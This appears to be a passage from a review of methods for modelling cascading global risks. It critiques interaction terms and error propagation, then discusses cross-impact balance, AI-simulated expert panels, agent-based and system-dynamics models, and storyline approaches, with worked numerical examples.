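A much simpler calculation shows how strongly the answer depends on it. Suppose $n$ disasters strike at once and each lowers world growth by 1.75 percentage points for ten years, after which growth returns to 3.5%. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of disasters, and each pair does extra damage equal to a fraction $c$ of one more disaster. Growth during the ten years, in per cent, is then

$$g = 3.5 - 1.75\left(n + c\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right).$$

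With three disasters and no interaction, GDP shrinks by 1.75% a year, ends the decade 16% lower and is back at its starting level 15 years after the start. With $c = 1$, the three pairs count as three more disasters. GDP then shrinks by 7% a year, ends the decade 52% lower and is back at its starting level after 31 years.

| Disasters at once | Years to recover, no interaction | Years to recover, $c = 0.5$ | Years to recover, $c = 1$ |
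|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GDP never falls | GDP never falls | GDP never falls |
| 2 | GDP never falls | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 23 | 31 |
| 4 | 20 | 37 | 54 |
| 5 | 26 | 54 | 85 |

If a severe outcome means failing to recover within 25 years, it takes five disasters to cause one without the interaction term, four with $c = 0.5$ and three with $c = 1$. The choice of $c$ therefore largely determines the answer the model is meant to provide.

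The multiplier of 1.1 to 1.3 probably matters less than the rule that growth turns negative and hardly rebounds. In the simple calculation, increasing the total damage from five disasters by 30% lengthens the recovery from 26 years to 34, whereas the rule excludes a recovery before the calculation begins. "No visible recovery" is therefore mostly an input to the model, though Undheim and Ahmad report it as a result.

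Costa and Aparicio's model in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a similar gap. It calculates indices of economic growth, well-being and technology from the levels of AI and renewable energy. They list an interaction term for all three indices, but their equations include it only for technology, and they don't explain how they would set its size.

### Links and errors

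Undheim and Ahmad did not try to trace cause and effect between indicators. Doing so would require far more information than exists. Each of the 19 indicators could affect the 18 others, which gives 342 directed links. The series for internet-connected devices covers only 2010 to 2022, or 13 yearly values, and nobody can estimate 18 separate influences from 13 observations. Each of the 171 pairs of indicators could also have a joint effect on any of the other 17, which adds 2,907 possible terms.

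Most of these links are probably close to zero, and a modeller could reasonably omit them. But someone has to decide which ones to omit, and a cascade is most dangerous when it runs through a link that people have overlooked.

Errors also multiply along a chain of causes, and the total depends on how far they are correlated. Take five links, each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Independent errors partly cancel, while perfectly correlated ones are all too high or all too low together. For errors that follow a lognormal distribution, the uncertainty in the final figure is a factor of

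$$F = 2^{\sqrt{5 + 20r}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the errors in any two links. The logarithms of the errors add up, and the 20 comes from counting each of the ten pairs of links twice.

| Correlation between errors | Factor of uncertainty | Range around a best estimate of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | $0.2 trillion to $4.7 trillion |
| 0.5 | 15 | $0.07 trillion to $15 trillion |
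| 1 | 32 | $0.03 trillion to $32 trillion |

Models of society are likely to have correlated errors. Experts who exaggerate how strongly people react to shocks will probably do so at every link, and so will a modeller who takes every estimate from the same historical crisis. A computer program that draws each link's value independently will then produce a range that is much too narrow. Errors can also offset one another, for example if governments intervene more forcefully when the earlier effects are worse, but a modeller would need evidence that governments do this.

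### Thresholds, adaptation and missing cases

The Cascade Institute (2025), a Canadian research centre that studies global crises, describes how slow stresses weaken a system until some event pushes it into crisis. A change in the growth rate represents this badly. If an electricity grid has 10% spare capacity, losing a power station that supplies 8% of demand does no harm, but losing two leaves a shortage of 6%. The interaction between the two losses accounts for all of the damage. Two failures of 4% each would have no effect even together, so no single multiplier fits both cases. Climate economists face the same difficulty in pricing tipping points.

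Overlapping losses and adaptation can each make an interaction term negative. A flood can't stop production at a factory that a war has already closed, and firms that learned to work remotely in one pandemic will lose less in the next. Models that allow only for amplification leave out both effects.

Governments also respond, but in the stories they mostly fail. In the scenario that combines AI with climate change, attempts to regulate AI fail "again and again". Undheim and Ahmad say that early intervention would make an enormous difference, but they don't vary it across their scenarios. Their template for recovery, the Great Depression, already includes the effects of what governments did at the time, so it can't show what would have happened without those actions. An alarming enough projection could also prompt a response that prevents the projected outcome.

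There are few past cases to learn from. Undheim and Ahmad mention the fall of the Maya, the Roman Empire, the British Empire and Nazi Germany as negative cascades, but these have so little in common that it is hard to derive a rate of decline from them. Their reassuring result about single disasters has a similar weakness, because it relies on the world having always recovered before, and nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that ended humanity.

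Smaller shocks are common enough to count. Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, studied shocks to individual countries from 1970 to 2019 and found that after 2000 their co-occurrence levelled off or declined in every region, although writers on the subject often suggest that crises increasingly coincide. It is harder to establish how much worse the damage gets when shocks coincide. In *Preparing for a future of interconnected shocks*, the Stockholm Resilience Centre points out that most databases omit some events, classify others inconsistently and lack estimates of the harm, particularly in poorer countries.

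### Cross-impact balance

Some of these problems are smaller if researchers ask only which developments are consistent with each other. Cross-impact balance, which its inventor explains in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009), does this with scores instead of physical units. Experts list a few factors and the states each can take, then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3.

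The following matrix is an invented example. Each factor has two states, and opposite states have opposite scores, so slow adoption scores −2 for high job losses.

| Influence of the row on the column | Fast adoption of AI | High job losses | Strict regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption of AI | – | +2 | −3 |
| High job losses | 0 | – | +2 |
| Strict regulation | −2 | 0 | – |

The −3 reflects a guess that firms that depend on AI will lobby against restrictions. A combination is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total score. Fast adoption, high job losses and loose regulation form a consistent combination. Loose regulation gives fast adoption +2, and fast adoption gives high job losses +2. Strict regulation gets −3 from fast adoption and +2 from high job losses, for a total of −1, so regulation stays loose. The only other consistent combination among the eight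 is slow adoption, low job losses and strict regulation.

If the experts think lobbying is weaker and change the −3 to −1, strict regulation scores +1 when adoption is fast and job losses are high. Regulation then tightens, adoption slows, job losses fall, regulation loosens, and adoption speeds up again. This cycle repeats endlessly. Changing one guess has left none of the eight combinations stable, where two were stable before.

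Morphological analysis treats a pair of outcomes as either possible or impossible, whereas cross-impact balance lets several weak influences outweigh a strong one. Cross-impact balance also captures indirect effects. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances each approve of a statement, reject it or have no opinion. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent, and in both, two people's opinions are linked although neither person directly influences the other.

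Cross-impact balance analysis suits politics, where few things have natural units of measurement. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, from the Cascade Institute, describes a model of ten global systems, each with three to five possible states. For global governance, the states range from "minimal engagement" to "thick global governance". Filling in the matrix takes between 810 and 2,250 judgments. The method identifies stable combinations of states, but it doesn't estimate when they will arrive, how much harm they will do or how likely they are.

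Collecting so many judgments from people is slow, so Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model to simulate the experts. They tested this on Germany's energy transition up to 2050, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulating five specialists. The panel debated and agreed on 15 factors with three states each, which makes about 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. It also gave each score a confidence level, and Ross and Ross ran the model 10,000 times, varying the scores more where confidence was low. Further simulated panels chose one pathway and turned it into figures for energy models, such as a carbon price.

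The procedure is cheap to repeat, and anyone can read the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. But one language model played every expert, so its misconceptions could cause correlated errors across all 1,890 scores, and the random variation around each score would not reveal them.

Politics is also the weakest part of this model. Public acceptance and the strictness of climate policy change between periods according to probabilities that the panel chose. In the selected pathway, policy tightens in 2045 because of a random draw. The panel also used its judgment to set the size of a small interaction term, which makes public support and fast permits together speed up power grid construction by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the method looks for stable states and can't represent a sudden break with the existing system, which is what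 most people fear from a cascade.

### Agents and feedback loops

An agent-based model can show how disasters interact without assuming the interactions in advance. The modeller gives many agents, such as firms and consumers, rules for responding to one another, then disturbs them and records what happens. In *Ripple resonance amplifies economic welfare loss from weather extremes*, Kuhla, Willner and colleagues (2021) used a model with 7,236 agents and about 1.8 million trade links to study heat stress, river floods and tropical cyclones in 2020–39. They first simulated each kind of disaster separately and added up the losses, then simulated all three together. The direct damage was the same, but consumers' losses were on average 21% higher in the combined simulation.

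The extra loss comes from higher prices. When a flood closes one supplier, its customers turn to others, who charge more because extra production is expensive. If a heatwave hits a second supplier at the same time, the remaining suppliers face twice as much extra demand and raise their prices by more than twice as much.

If three disasters in the simple growth calculation did 21% more damage together than separately, the world would need 18 years to recover, compared with 15 without interaction and 31 with $c = 1$. This is some evidence that a very strong interaction term needs justifying, though not decisive, because the weather shocks are far smaller than a nuclear war or a runaway AI, and thresholds might matter more in a larger disaster.

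The size of the interaction also depends on the place and the kind of shock. Kuhla and colleagues put it at 16% for the European Union, 17% for the United States and 27% for China. Anders Levermann, one of the same researchers, also reported on extreme weather during an economic crisis. According to Clean Energy Wire, the crisis raises households' losses by 35% in the EU, doubles them in the United States and almost triples them in China.

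Kuhla and colleagues could draw on a database of trade between sectors and countries, and could reasonably assume that firms seek profits. A comparable agent-based model of AI's effects would need information on which banks, hospitals and power companies rely on which AI providers, and what each would do if a provider failed. That information exists, at least in principle, so an outage or cyberattack seems a good first case. Voters and ministers are much harder to model, because researchers don't agree on rules for how they behave.

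System dynamics models totals instead of individual agents. A modeller writes equations for a few quantities that build up or run down over time, and for the feedback between them. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s study, linked population, industry, food, resources and pollution in this way.

Such a model is useful for studying delays. Suppose firms automate another 5% of office work each year, but public opposition leads to restrictions that reduce that increase by a quarter of the share already automated. If opposition reacts within a year, automation rises smoothly towards 20% and stays there. If opposition lags by four years, automation climbs to 32.5%, falls as restrictions take effect, and then swings around 20% for years. The long-run level is the same, but many more people lose their jobs in the meantime.

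A model like this can run on very little data, but people would need much more data to have reason to believe its results. Nobody has measured how strongly voters react to automation or how long they take to react, and both numbers in this example are invented. The model is probably most useful for finding out whether the speed of the reaction matters more than its strength. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) uses diagrams of feedback loops between systems to show how a crisis can amplify itself. Drawing such a diagram, even without numbers, forces people to state which causes they have in mind.

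### Storylines

Climate scientists sometimes avoid estimating probabilities by tracing a single chain of events. In this storyline approach, they might take a real flood, keep the same weather pattern without estimating how likely it is, and calculate how much more rain would fall in a warmer world. They can then work out which districts would flood and which hospitals would lose power. Undheim and Ahmad note that the IPCC has made limited use of storylines, which some researchers think would make scenarios easier to understand.

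Storylines differ from the prose scenarios of GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations because the researcher fixes the most uncertain steps and calculates the others, which also limits how much errors grow. If three of five steps have stated values and the other two are each uncertain by a factor of two, the final figure is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 when the errors are independent and 4 when they are perfectly correlated. If all five steps were that uncertain, the factors would be 4.7 and 32. The narrower range holds only if the three fixed steps happen as described.

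For AI, a team could start with a well-documented ransomware attack on a hospital network and suppose that the attackers had a system able to break into ten networks at once. Engineers could estimate how long each hospital would be offline, and health economists could estimate the cost of cancelled operations. If nobody could calculate how the public would react, the team could write two versions of that step and follow each one. This method would require detailed records of one incident and a specialist for each step, but no matrix of 342 influences. A government could not use the results alone to decide how much to spend on prevention, because that depends on how likely the attack is.
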